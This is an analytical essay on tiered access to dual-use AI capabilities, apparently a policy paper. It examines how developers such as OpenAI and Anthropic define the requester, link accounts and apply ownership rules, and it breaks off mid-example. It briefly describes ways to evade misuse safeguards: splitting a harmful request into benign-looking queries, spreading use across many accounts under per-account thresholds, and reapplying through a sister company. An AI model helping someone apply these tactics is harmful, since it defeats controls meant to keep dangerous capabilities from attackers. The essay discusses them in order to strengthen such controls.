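# Who Counts as One Actor When Access to Dangerous AI Capabilities Is Tiered

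## Why access tiers need a definition of the requester

An access tier is a level of AI capability, or of reduced refusals, that a developer opens only to people or organisations that meet stated conditions. Developers of the most capable models run such tiers mainly in cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI, for instance, limits its specialist cybersecurity models to applicants it has separately approved, according to its developer documentation page *Cybersecurity checks*. For biological research, it takes applications from eligible researchers at approved organisations. Everyone else gets a general model that refuses more.

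Developers use tiers because the capabilities are dual-use, meaning they can serve both protection and harm. A program that demonstrates how to exploit a software flaw helps defenders decide which flaw to patch first, but it also helps attackers break in. Refusing all such requests would turn away the defenders along with the attackers. In science, *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of when models should refuse biological questions, likewise counts the refusal of harmless questions as a real loss for researchers. Judging requests by content alone isn't enough, because the same request can be proper from one person and dangerous from another, so developers also sort the people who ask. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach to preventing severe harm, argues that limiting a dangerous capability to vetted users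 and uses leaves fewer openings for misuse.

Tiered access depends heavily on knowing who is asking. The developer receives a request from an account, which may be used by one person, a laboratory, a company with subsidiaries, or a reseller passing on its customers' requests. The requester is the party that asks for access or holds the credentials. The actor is the person, organisation or group that a rule treats as a single unit for judging, counting or banning. The two are often the same, but when they differ, the developer vets the requester while the actor gets the capability.

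The usual starting point is a know-your-customer (KYC) check. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) defines a KYC scheme as a requirement that businesses verify their clients' identities before giving them access to certain goods or services. Many such checks also cover a client's owners and purposes. But a developer can know every customer's name and still not know that two of them are working together. To identify such customers, it needs a linking test, the rule or evidence it uses to treat two accounts or parties as one actor. It also needs an aggregation rule, which states what it adds up across linked parties, over what period and against what limit.

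### Three jobs for one definition

A definition of the actor determines who may enter a tier (eligibility), whose use the developer adds together when applying a limit (accounting), and who loses access along with an offender (sanction). There is no reason to expect one definition to suit all three.

A security firm might have 200 analysts and a sister company under the same owner. The firm is the natural unit for eligibility, because it signs the contract, runs the security controls and can be taken to court. It may be too small a unit for accounting, because the two companies share one pool of results if analysts at the sister company can read the outputs on a shared drive. The right unit for sanctions depends on how the misuse happened. If one analyst misused the tool and the firm reported it, banning the firm would also punish 199 analysts who did nothing wrong. If the directors ordered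 the misuse, banning only the firm would let them apply again through the sister company.

Academic programmes often state who may apply for access without stating who is liable for its use. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examines the public terms of ten programmes that give researchers frontier models or computing power. Six award credits, two award seats, one allocates computing resources and one mixes forms. Nine state who may apply. Two AI-assisted coding passes looked for terms assigning liability for use or added participants, and found none in five and seven programmes respectively. The passes agreed only modestly on this item because they differed over whether a duty to administer an account amounts to liability, so the range is safer than either number. The paper also follows a single award, a workspace with 25 seats at a US university. The provider's terms let a verified principal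 investigator add researchers from the lab, so verifying one person could give a whole group access.

When a business builds a product on OpenAI's models, OpenAI may count risky requests across the whole organisation but block only an individual end user, depending on what the business has built. OpenAI's *safety checks* describes a classifier that sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. An organisation that repeatedly reaches high thresholds gets an error and a warning email, and if the requests continue past a set time, usually seven days, the whole organisation loses access to the model. A business can limit the block by attaching a "safety identifier", a stable code for each end user, to every request. OpenAI can then block one identifier without cutting off the rest of the organisation.

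OpenAI also relies on the business customer to do much of the work of linking a person's activity. Identifiers do not carry over between OpenAI's interfaces or sessions, so a person who uses two interfaces or sessions counts as one actor only if the business sends the same code each time. OpenAI's *safety best practices* permit a session code for visitors who have not logged in, which makes the unit closer to a visit than to a person. OpenAI also asks businesses to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, because otherwise the block has little effect.

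A developer could try to avoid defining the requester by judging each request by itself. When OpenAI introduced safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, it announced on its *Cyber Safety* page that it planned to move from account-level to request-level checks in most cases. A request-level check has the real advantage that it doesn't add up separate requests or cut off a requester's colleagues. But a developer that never looks across queries will have trouble noticing when someone breaks a harmful request into many queries that each look benign, which Shah and colleagues list among the attacks developers should test for. A more basic weakness is that, under tiered access, whether a request is acceptable depends partly on who sent it.

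### Split errors and merge errors

Suppose a developer reviews any account that sends more than 1,000 sensitive requests in a month. One actor holds 20 accounts and sends 800 such requests from each that month. No account crosses the threshold, so all 16,000 requests go unreviewed, even though the total is sixteen times the threshold. This is a split error, in which the rule treats one actor as several, so limits and bans don't effectively restrict that actor.

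Under a threshold of *T* requests per account, an actor with *n* accounts can send up to *n* × *T* requests without review. The threshold is therefore only as effective as the obstacles to getting another account. This is why the use of many false identities, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack, is an old problem for rules that set a limit for each user.

Lowering the threshold is a poor fix. A threshold of 700 would catch all 20 accounts, but it would also catch every honest customer who sends between 700 and 1,000 requests, and someone could still evade it by spreading the same total across more accounts. Linking accounts works better, because linking just two of the 20 gives a combined total of 1,600 requests, which triggers a review.

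The same 20 accounts could instead belong to 20 researchers at one university who work on unrelated projects. If the developer adds the accounts together, it gets the same 16,000 and opens the same review, though none of the researchers came near the limit. This is a merge error, in which the rule treats separate actors as one and subjects one of them to a limit or a ban because of what another did.

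Merge errors do much more harm when they lead to sanctions. Suppose a university gives its staff and students a model through one organisational account, and a single student uses it to seek help with something forbidden. If the developer can sanction only the organisation as a whole, it must either leave the student with access or cut off everyone at the university, including people who had no means of knowing what the student was doing. OpenAI's documentation recommends user identifiers because they reduce the chance that one user's misuse will disrupt access for the wider organisation, but it does not require them.

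Usage volume cannot distinguish a front organization with 20 accounts from a department with 20 researchers, because the totals are the same. A test for whether accounts belong to one actor needs other evidence, such as common ownership, a shared means of payment or the same identity document. A shared network is weak evidence, because 20 accounts on one network could belong to a single operator or to different people on an ordinary campus.

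The more evidence a developer requires before linking, the fewer strangers it merges but the more fronts it misses. The right balance probably depends on what the link is used for. A mistaken link that leads to a review takes up an analyst's time and tries the customer's patience, but the analyst can undo it. A mistaken link that leads to a ban can stop a laboratory's work. This is a reason to use a loose test when adding up use and a stricter one when punishing. OpenAI's cybersecurity rules partly follow this approach, since OpenAI withdraws an individual end user's access only after human review and warnings. For its biology rules, OpenAI states that it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, so a wrong block is difficult to correct.

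### What published proposals say about the unit

Shah and colleagues base access review on two policies. The use-case policy defines which purposes justify access. An applicant files a statement of intended use, much as a scientist submits a protocol for dual-use research, and the developer then checks whether the applicant's queries match it. The warning signs, taken from banking, are connections from sanctioned countries, use beyond the expected volume, and a change in who owns the account. The user policy covers the applicant's identity and trustworthiness. A developer could ask for government identification, search terrorist lists and press reports, and review the applicant's past queries. For riskier customers, they point to enhanced checks in finance, which can include a full list of beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company. They also cite bank customers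 who split transactions across days and accounts to stay below a reporting limit.

The authors provide most of the elements of a linking test but do not define one. Their unit remains the "user" or the "account", and they do not settle when two accounts belong to one user, or whether a company and its subsidiaries count as one. When discussing monitoring, they list the past interactions of *other* users among the evidence that may reveal misuse, but do not specify which other users to consider. They do, however, describe access control for AI as an emerging area with many unexplored options, and they offer finance as a point of reference rather than a finished design.

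Differential access is a strategy for giving defenders a lead over attackers in the use of AI with strong cyber capabilities. Its proponents describe approaches ranging from actively promoting low-risk tools, through managed access, to denying access by default to the most dangerous ones. The unit is the "defender", which can be anyone from a maker of operating systems to a lone security researcher. The developer rates each defender by maturity (how securely it can use the tool) and criticality (how much else depends on it). Vetting may include an organisation's legal status, its security practices and the background of specific employees, so the strategy covers the people inside an organisation more closely than the other proposals do. It has no comparable rule for organisations inside a corporate group.

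The proposal also allows for intermediaries. A vetted security company may use a restricted model on behalf of many smaller customers, and the developer can expect that company to run KYC checks. This is a sensible way to reach a water utility or a school with no security staff, but it leaves open whether the intermediary and its customers are one actor or many, and whose limit each use counts against. The proposal leaves the detailed KYC criteria and the assignment of actual organisations and individuals to tiers for later research.

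Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, want regulators or a standards body, rather than developers, to run the tiers. Tier 1, for learning, allows anonymous use. Tier 2, for research and development, requires registration and identity checks that get stricter as capability rises. Tier 3, the frontier, is for vetted organisations and purposes, and access is logged and can be revoked. They say every Tier 3 access "is then traceable to an accountable party", but they never define that party. It could be the employee using the model, the employer that signed the agreement or the employer's parent company.

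The formal part of the proposal has the same gap. Toh and Jain score a system on its capability *C*, its autonomy *A*, the stakes of its domain *D*, and its usage and safety record *S*. Each score points to a tier from 1 to 3, and the system goes into the highest tier that any of them indicates:

*T* = max{*T*_C(*C*), *T*_A(*A*), *T*_D(*D*), *T*_S(*S*)}

A further variable *X* measures how widely the system is available, from 0 (no access) to 1 (anonymous download by anyone). It must stay below a ceiling *B*(*C*, *A*, *D*, *S*) that falls as the risks rise. All four scores describe the system. Identity is only one part of a general term for how much control an access regime retains. The formulas can yield a limit on how widely to open a model, but they can't be used to determine whether two applicants are the same actor under different names.

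Narrower proposals tie access to the individual. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) would attach a verification step to each category of content. For moderate-risk categories, commercial identity services or ORCID, a registry of researchers, would suffice, at a one-time cost of under $2 per user. High-risk categories would require professional certifications. The cheap checks would mainly deter misuse and leave a trail for investigators. A developer could also compare the records across accounts for evidence of a link, but would need a rule about what a match means. *BioTIER* ties access to both the person and an institution, recommending that some restricted biological content be available to verified scientific users under institutional oversight. It adds that neighbouring fields already verify users by institutional affiliation, but that nobody has done so systematically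 for AI biosecurity.

These proposals have a good deal on how to check a requester and very little on where the requester ends. Six questions bring out the definition at work in any access rule, whether it governs AI models, rented computing power, synthetic DNA or bank accounts:

- **Unit.** Does the rule treat an account, a person, an organisation, a corporate group or a set of cooperating parties as one?
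- **Linking test.** What relation makes two parties one actor: ownership, control, a shared purpose, coordinated conduct?
- **Evidence.** What must the gatekeeper see before it applies the test, and does that evidence come from the applicant, from a third party or from the gatekeeper's own records?
- **Quantity summed.** Does the gatekeeper add up requests, money, computing power or material across linked parties, or does it add up nothing?
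- **Period.** Over what stretch of time does the count run, and when does it start again?
- **Consequence.** What happens to the linked parties once the rule applies, and can one of them get out by showing that the link was wrong?

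## Approved people, organisations and keys in OpenAI's Daybreak programme

OpenAI answers some of these questions in detail in Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme, and leaves others open. It vets individuals and companies separately. An approved company chooses which of its staff and systems get access, so OpenAI usually vets a larger unit than the person or system that sends the requests.

### From one identity check to two tiers

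OpenAI started with a simpler check. In April 2025, it began requiring companies to verify themselves before using upcoming models through its application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests to a model. According to heise's *AI access only with verification*, a representative had to present an official identity document, and each person could complete only one verification every 90 days. The requirement did not apply to models that OpenAI had already released.

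The 90-day limit is a modest aggregation rule that counts the organisations one person vouches for. Someone who wanted 20 verified organisations and had only their own passport would have to wait 90 days 19 times, which comes to more than four and a half years. With 20 willing representatives, there would be no wait. An operator who doesn't want to wait therefore needs another person's identity for each extra front organisation, rather than just another email address. That is a serious obstacle for someone working alone and a much smaller one for a company or a state. OpenAI had reason to think about states because it had found, as heise also recalled, that accounts with potential links to the North Korean government had used ChatGPT to work on code for attacking remote desktop connections. The limit also falls short of a linking test, because it slows a representative down without treating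 two organisations with the same representative as one actor.

OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, asking applicants for further identification and a description of their professional use, which identity alone doesn't reveal. In April it added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive model for vetted defenders, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*. Daybreak followed in May. On 10 August OpenAI split Daybreak into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026).

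OpenAI also narrowed the part of an account that customers had to reserve for approved use. It calls an API customer's account an organisation, which the customer can divide into projects. ChatGPT users at the same company share a workspace. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* told customers to reserve a whole organisation or workspace for internal security work, so a company that ran a public chatbot on OpenAI's models needed a separate account for its security team. By November, such a company could generally keep one API organisation and enable Daybreak in a single internal project. OpenAI's *Daybreak* help collection lists a guide to consolidating the accounts. The change probably also reduces split errors, because OpenAI can more easily recognise a company as one customer when it has one account instead of two.

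On 30 November 2026 the levels stood as follows.

| Level | Who can hold it | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any customer with access to the model | Ordinary safeguards, no specialist cybersecurity models |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models, including GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations, with rare individual exceptions | Fewer refusals on newer general models as well, and access to the specialist GPT-5.6 Cyber |
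| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations with a further approval for this model | Access to the newer specialist model |

Two users with identical settings can get different answers to the same question because their employers hold different approvals. A user with only Blue switched on normally gets the ordinary safeguards on GPT-6 Astra, one of the general models. If that user works in a workspace that OpenAI has approved for Red, Astra refuses fewer requests.

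### The route for individuals

Individuals can apply only for Blue, and they must be at least 18. OpenAI sets out the process in this order:

1. The applicant signs in to the account they want to use and opens a checklist. The account needs an eligible paid plan.
2. They turn on Advanced Account Security, a stricter sign-in setting. It requires two secure sign-in methods, one of which must work across devices. For Daybreak, at least one must be a physical security key that meets FIDO2, a standard for signing in with cryptographic keys in place of passwords.
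3. They save recovery keys and sign in again. From then on, passwords and codes sent by email or text message no longer open the account.
4. They verify their identity. OpenAI uses Persona, an identity-checking company, for this step. It includes a government ID check and further signals such as the health of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.
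5. They choose which hardware key they will use for Daybreak.
6. They check the result. OpenAI may still refuse someone who has completed every step.

People who already had individual access had to meet the new conditions too. OpenAI first gave them until 1 September 2026 and then moved the deadline to 1 October.

Biometric Update distinguishes the identity check, which connects a real person to an account, from the key, which protects that account at later sign-ins. OpenAI sees the person's passport once. After that, it has evidence only that whoever signs in has the key or another of the account's sign-in methods, and it infers that this is still the person it checked.

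OpenAI accepts only security keys whose secret nobody can copy to another device. When a user registers a new key, OpenAI must be able to verify signed information from the key about its model. A passkey on a phone or in a password manager does not meet these requirements, though the user may keep one as a second method. These rules should work well against a thief who has tricked a vetted researcher into revealing a password. They do less to stop a researcher from letting a colleague use the account, because the key cannot show who is using it.

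If a user turns off Advanced Account Security or removes the last qualifying key, OpenAI may withdraw individual access. The user must then fix the security setup, verify their identity again and reapply, with no guarantee of approval. This is strict but reasonable, because OpenAI cannot know who used the account while the stronger protection was off.

Users can also lose access through no fault of their own. OpenAI found a technical error in its verification process, removed Blue from the affected individual accounts and apologised. It asked those users to reapply under the current requirements and did not guarantee they would regain access. OpenAI's support staff can't override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. Some applicants get a second attempt, but an honest researcher who fails the check for an unclear reason has little basis for contesting the decision.

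### Why membership of a Business workspace is not enough

OpenAI requires a member of a ChatGPT Business or Team workspace who holds Blue as an individual to meet the same security conditions as anyone else. An employer's subscription does not replace the hardware key.

OpenAI doesn't give its reason, but the structure of the two routes suggests one. Individual approval depends on a check of one person and on the security of that person's account. Membership of a workspace is evidence that an administrator has let the person in, and perhaps that somebody pays for the seat, but not that OpenAI has examined the company. If membership were enough, the administrator of an unvetted company could take over part of OpenAI's vetting. An approved company is different because OpenAI has looked at the business and can hold it to a contract.

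Some employees cannot complete the individual route with their work accounts, because OpenAI does not offer Advanced Account Security on accounts that an enterprise manages or on accounts under an email domain that a company has verified and claimed. These employees need their employer to apply, or they need a separate personal account. For other workspace accounts, whether the setting is available depends on the configuration. A Business member who is reminded to enrol but finds no way to do so has to write to OpenAI's support team.

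### The route for organisations

The organisational route begins with the company and reaches individual employees only at the end. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, in its November 2026 version, describes most of the following steps:

1. Someone applies for the company. The guide has this person fill in an intake form. By 30 November companies could apply inside OpenAI's products, where any employee could start the application but only an administrator could submit it. One approval covers both the API and ChatGPT with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Governments have a separate form.
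2. Persona emails the company's contact to carry out a "Know Your Business" check, the corporate version of a KYC check. OpenAI then makes its own enquiries into whether the company is eligible and suitable.
3. OpenAI decides whether the company gets Blue, Red or both, and confirms which users, accounts and models the approval covers.
4. The company switches the access on, because every control starts in the off position. For the API, an owner of the API organisation enables a named project. The owner of a mere project cannot do this, and nobody can do it for the default project. For ChatGPT and Codex, a workspace owner enables Daybreak for a chosen role, such as "penetration testers", and assigns people to it.
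5. A company with Red must also enforce single sign-on, which makes staff enter through the company's own login system. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI by default accepts API requests only from network addresses on an approved list.
6. The user or the software asks for Daybreak when sending a request. In Codex, a user who leaves the switch off gets the ordinary safeguards.

Suppose the security firm from the earlier example, with its 200 analysts, gets Red. The workspace owner creates a role for 12 penetration testers, and the owner of the API organisation enables one project for an automatic code scanner. OpenAI has checked the firm and, according to the August 2026 form, the government ID of the person who applied. The onboarding steps don't require the other analysts to show a passport or buy a hardware key. The firm vouches for them, as the principal investigator does in Lavinda's university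 award.

The two paths also leave different evidence of who acted. A penetration tester who signs in through the workspace uses a personal login that the firm controls. The scanner uses a project's API key, and OpenAI lets approved users or services send requests with that key. If four engineers run jobs with it, the key alone identifies only the project. The approved network address narrows down where a request came from, but a whole office may share one address. To find out which engineer sent a harmful request, the firm would need its own logs or the end-user codes that OpenAI recommends for businesses.

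The arrangement has clear advantages over vetting every analyst. The firm knows who has left, who has changed teams and who needs the tool, and it can remove a person from a role in minutes. OpenAI could hardly keep such records for every customer. The arrangement is weak when the firm is careless or dishonest, because the firm runs the internal controls that should restrain it.

### The contract behind an organisation's approval

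Companies that applied through the August 2026 form also accepted a participant addendum, a contract that becomes part of their main services agreement with OpenAI. In it, OpenAI defines the customer as the entity named in the form. The customer may use the programme only for approved defensive work by "its own personnel", and may give access only to staff with a valid need.

The central term, "Approved Access Credentials", covers the organisation ID, API keys and specific end-user IDs that OpenAI has approved. An organisation ID represents a company's whole API account, a key represents one project and a user ID represents a single login. The customer is responsible for everything that happens under any of them, so OpenAI can hold the company to account without proving which employee typed a request.

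A company that gives false information in the form, or fails to report in writing any change to that information, commits a material breach. OpenAI may suspend or end access at its sole discretion and without a refund. If a third party brings a claim because someone used the credentials in breach of the addendum, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, and the limits on liability in the main agreement do not apply. Government bodies that cannot legally accept the clause on third-party claims are exempt from it.

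OpenAI's power to suspend is broad enough to produce a merge error. OpenAI has identifiers for smaller units and could in principle cut off one user or one project, but the addendum does not require it to try that first. If one of the 12 penetration testers attacked a stranger's server, OpenAI would be entitled to suspend the entire firm.

The addendum bars the customer from passing the credentials to third parties, and from sharing or selling access to the capabilities behind them. Written consent from OpenAI can lift at least part of the ban. In the English text from 9 August, the exception for consent comes at the end of the sentence, and a reader could take it to cover only the sharing or sale of access. In the Japanese text from 29 August (OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*), the exception comes before both prohibitions and plainly applies to both. The difference would matter to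 a company that wanted to lend its keys to a subcontractor.

The base contract can add a rule about individual people. The version for US government customers, which the General Services Administration (the federal purchasing agency) approved on 30 April 2026, forbids customers to share login credentials between several users or to resell or lease an account (OpenAI, 2026). Without the rule against sharing, a login could not count as evidence of a single person.

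OpenAI has changed the application process since August. By 28 November it had renamed the form *Request Daybreak Access*, and the form opened by asking whether the applicant was a government entity or working in direct support of one. Companies that now apply inside the product may accept different contract wording. The restrictions seem to be the same in substance, since OpenAI's November guidance still limits Daybreak to approved internal users and forbids resale, proxying (passing on other people's requests) and embedding the capability in products for others.

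Government access, by contrast, depends more on the purpose of the work than on who employs the worker. Under the August terms, contractors, defence companies, systems integrators and cybersecurity vendors may use it only to support the approved government work, not for their own corporate security or to develop commercial products. An engineer at a defence contractor could use the model to protect a ministry's network but not her employer's. OpenAI would have difficulty telling the two uses apart from her credentials alone, because she is the same person at the same company. It would have to look at the content of the requests or the systems they concern.

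### Consultants and their clients

It is harder to tell whether commercial contractors qualify. Suppose a hospital hires a consultancy to test its network. The consultancy seems to qualify because OpenAI allows Daybreak users to test systems they do not own if they have explicit authorisation, and lists authorised penetration testing among the uses of Red. But OpenAI also limits use to a customer's internal security work and expressly excludes "externally offered security services", which are what a consultancy sells.

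The exclusion is probably the safer reading for a firm that tests other people's networks. OpenAI directs externally facing work to a separate partner programme, divided into product integrations and managed services. Firms can register interest in a future phase through OpenAI's *Become a Daybreak partner*, but OpenAI warns that registering does not guarantee access. The trade press read the August launch more generously. *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models* (Ticong, 2026) presented the new tiers as an option for managed security providers, which look after other companies' defences.

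The hospital could instead apply in its own name and put the consultants in its own workspace. That would depend on whether they count as the hospital's "personnel", a word the addendum doesn't define, although a company's main agreement with OpenAI might. An independent consultant who works on the hospital's premises for a year looks much like staff, but a team of six that visits for a week and serves four of the hospital's competitors does not.

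When a hospital hires a consultancy to test its network, whom OpenAI vets depends on which of them is the customer. If the hospital is the customer, OpenAI checks the hospital and relies on it to choose decent consultants. If the consultancy is the customer and has 30 clients, one approval covers 30 networks whose owners OpenAI may never have examined. That isn't necessarily worse, because a specialist firm may handle an exploit more safely than a hospital would, and small clients may have nobody able to run the tool. But OpenAI would then depend on the consultancy to confirm that each client owns the network it wants tested.

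### One person with two approvals

A security researcher can hold Blue on a personal account and also work for a company with Red. OpenAI's rules make this quite likely, because someone whose work account belongs to an enterprise can't use it for the individual route. OpenAI will then have approved the researcher's two credentials on different evidence: a passport and a hardware key for the personal account, and possibly only the employer's word and its login system for the work account.

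OpenAI tells users to work in the account or workspace named in their approval. This determines which credential to use for a task, but not whether OpenAI treats the account and the workspace as one actor. If the employer removes the researcher from the Red role for misconduct, the guidance doesn't specify whether the personal Blue approval should end too. It also doesn't specify whether a ban on the personal account should extend to the employer, which may never have known the account existed.

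OpenAI's Daybreak guidance also states no limit on a person's total use across accounts. If OpenAI counts use by account, a researcher who divides sensitive requests between a personal account and a work account will be counted as two actors, which is a split error. OpenAI may well link such accounts internally through names or devices, and it has good reasons not to publish how. Still, the researcher and the employer both have reason to want to know whether a mistake on one account will affect the other.

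### Customers who come through Amazon

Companies can also reach Daybreak through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers models from several developers. Amazon made two specialised OpenAI cybersecurity models available there to eligible customers on 11 August 2026. Companies buying through Amazon still need OpenAI's approval by the standard Daybreak route. They accept a different base agreement, but the August addendum applies to them too.

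The definition of credentials fits Bedrock customers less well. An organisation ID is OpenAI's label for an account on its platform, but a Bedrock customer works from an Amazon account, which the addendum does not mention. The terms "API keys" and "end user IDs" might be broad enough to cover Amazon's equivalents, and a given customer's approval may specify this. But if a company has one OpenAI organisation and five Amazon accounts, the published terms do not make clear which of them OpenAI has approved.

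OpenAI also doesn't say how it adds up use across the two platforms. A company that sends half its requests directly and half through Amazon is one legal customer with one intake form, so it makes sense to treat it as one actor. Whether that is possible in practice depends on what Amazon tells OpenAI about individual accounts and requests. If Amazon passes on little, OpenAI could approve the right company and still not notice that moderate use on each platform came from the same team.

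### Companies under the same owner

The largest gap concerns affiliates, which are companies tied together by ownership or control. The addendum covers "the entity named in the Intake Form" and that entity's own personnel. On a literal reading, a sister company is a third party, so its analysts need either OpenAI's written consent or an approval of their own. The customer must protect "OpenAI and its affiliates" from claims, but there is no matching wording for the customer's affiliates.

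A strict reading works reasonably well for eligibility. It stops a parent company with 40 subsidiaries from treating one approval as 41, and requires each new entity to undergo its own business check. But it causes problems for groups that are separate companies only on paper. Many firms employ their security staff through one subsidiary and own their servers through another. The second subsidiary can authorise the first's staff to test its servers, so the tests would be lawful, but it is less certain that they would still count as "internal" security work.

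The strict reading is much weaker for counting and punishing actors. If the directors of a banned firm applied again through its sister company, the published rules contain no test that would link the two applications. They also don't specify whether an innocent sister company would keep its access. The approved firm could also pass on what it learned, since a ban on sharing "access to the capabilities" does not obviously cover a finished report that the model helped to write.

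OpenAI has not published a shareholding threshold, a definition of control or a list of corporate relationships that would make two customers count as one, though it may have an internal rule. Business checks commonly ask about owners, and OpenAI reserves the right to request more documents at any time. The addendum requires notice of material changes, so a customer that gets a new parent company would presumably have to report it if the form had asked about ownership. OpenAI would have discretion over how to respond.

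## Anthropic's 50 percent rule for companies under common ownership

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published a shareholding threshold, which OpenAI's Daybreak terms lack. In its post *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025), Anthropic says it refuses any company, wherever it operates, that is more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in a region where Anthropic doesn't offer its products. If a Beijing firm holds 70 percent of a software company in Singapore, the Singapore company can't use Claude, even if all its staff and servers are in Singapore.

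The rule determines only who may become a customer. It excludes a subsidiary when its parent is excluded, but it doesn't combine the usage of companies in the same group or extend a ban from one to another. It wouldn't stop a banned American company from applying again through an American sister company if neither has an owner in an unsupported region.

### The subsidiary problem

Anthropic's terms already excluded certain regions for legal, regulatory and security reasons. Companies from those regions kept using Claude, in some cases through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. The terms treated a parent and its foreign subsidiary as separate actors, which was a split error. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*, the Financial Times pointed to a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore that helped their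 owners get around controls and acquire US technology. The newspaper named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the groups the new rule could affect.

Anthropic gives several reasons for applying the rule across borders. Companies controlled by authoritarian states can face legal orders to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and Anthropic argues that such orders are hard to resist wherever a company operates and whatever its staff prefer. A subsidiary could also build applications that end up serving a military, or train its own model on Claude's outputs (distillation). Anthropic adds that these companies could then compete globally with American and allied firms.

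These reasons don't all call for the same measure of ownership. If the concern is that a government might order a parent to obtain data from its subsidiary, the parent's control over the subsidiary matters most. A parent that appoints the whole board would be a serious risk even if it took only a third of the profits. If the concern is competition, the share of the profits matters more. Anthropic uses one percentage for both, which is simple but leaves some doubt about how to count ownership in harder cases.

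An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule's effect on revenue would be in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who worked in China for many years, expected a smaller effect. In International Business Times' *US AI Giant Anthropic Bars Chinese-owned Entities*, he noted that American AI companies already faced barriers in the Chinese market and that many Chinese groups had chosen local models. The executive's figure is an estimate without a published breakdown, but it suggests that the subsidiaries were more than a few minor customers.

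Anthropic later estimated that customers whose use broke its rules brought in 5 to 7 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). Customers can break Anthropic's rules in many ways that have nothing to do with their owners, so the estimate doesn't isolate revenue from companies that the ownership rule excludes and is little help in measuring that rule's cost.

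The rule applies to all access to Claude, including the ordinary models. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) require users to comply with its Supported Regions Policy, which sets out where and to whom it offers Claude. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* require the same of business customers and their users. The Decoder reported that the rule also covers companies that reach Claude through a cloud provider.

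A mistaken link therefore harms a company more here than in Daybreak. A company that Anthropic wrongly treats as part of a restricted group loses all access to Claude, including for translation and bookkeeping.

### What the November 2026 policy says about owners

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on 8 October, announced revised rules that took effect on 12 November. Under the revised regional policy, Anthropic refuses any entity that is registered or headquartered in an unsupported region, or that is majority-owned or controlled by people or organisations there, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* reported that the ownership test covers direct and indirect holdings and applies to Claude's apps, its API and its models on cloud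 platforms and through resellers.

The wording is broader than the 2025 announcement in two ways. First, it covers individual owners as well as companies. If someone living in Shenzhen personally owned 60 percent of a firm in Dublin, the new wording would cover the firm. The 2025 percentage test would not have applied to it, because the owner was not a company with a headquarters. Second, control is now a separate reason for refusal. In 2025 Anthropic wrote of companies whose "ownership structures" put them under control from an unsupported region, which suggests control through shares. But a lender that can replace a company's board may control it without owning any shares.

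It is less clear that the November update introduced any of this. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic described the update as a clarification. Kommersant called the treatment of corporate control the key change, though it noted that Anthropic was explaining earlier rules. The Geek's *Anthropic не вводила новый запрет на Claude для россиян* rejected the idea of a new ban and traced the restrictions to 2025. According to Al-Manar's *أنثروبيك توضح قيود استخدام Claude في روسيا والصين*, the Russian site Rozetked found the same provisions in the policy's previous version, dated 12 May 2026. That account is second-hand, but if it is right, Anthropic broadened the wording between September 2025 and May 2026 and changed little about ownership in November.

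Press accounts also differ on which individual owners count. EconoTimes describes them as people *in* unsupported regions, while Kommersant and Al-Manar describe them as people *from* those regions. The difference would matter to a Chinese engineer who moved to Toronto ten years ago and owns all of a Canadian start-up. For users, The Geek explains that citizenship alone doesn't exclude a Russian who lives in a supported country and works for an independent local company. It would be odd to treat the same person as a restricted owner after she founds her own company.

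### The Treasury and Commerce rules

The US government has two similar rules. The older one comes from the Office of Foreign Assets Control, the part of the Treasury that administers sanctions. The Treasury keeps a list of people and companies whose property it has blocked, and Americans generally may not deal with them. Under guidance from August 2014, it also treats a company as blocked if one or more people or companies on the list together own at least 50 percent of it, directly or indirectly. The company itself need not be on the list. Control alone doesn't trigger this rule, but the Treasury advises caution with companies that a blocked person controls, because it may add them to the list later.

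The Commerce Department adopted a similar test, the affiliates rule, on 29 September 2025, less than four weeks after Anthropic's announcement. Commerce keeps its own lists of foreign parties that need a licence to receive certain American goods and technology. It had generally treated a listed company's subsidiary as a separate party unless it was also listed. The new rule extended the licence requirement to any foreign company in which listed parties together held 50 percent or more.

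Commerce suspended the affiliates rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China. Unless Commerce has extended the suspension, exporters have had to apply the rule again since 10 November 2026.

Anthropic's percentage test resembles these government rules but applies to a different group of owners. The government rules cover subsidiaries of parties that an agency has singled out, so they don't affect the subsidiaries of an ordinary Chinese furniture maker. Anthropic would refuse those subsidiaries because its rule covers every parent company headquartered in an unsupported region. The rule therefore excludes companies that nobody has accused of anything, but it also lets Anthropic refuse a subsidiary before an agency has investigated and listed its parent.

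### Three ownership structures

In the simplest difficult case, a restricted company A owns 60 percent of company B, which owns 60 percent of company C. B and C are based in countries that Anthropic supports. There are two common ways to work out A's indirect stake in C.

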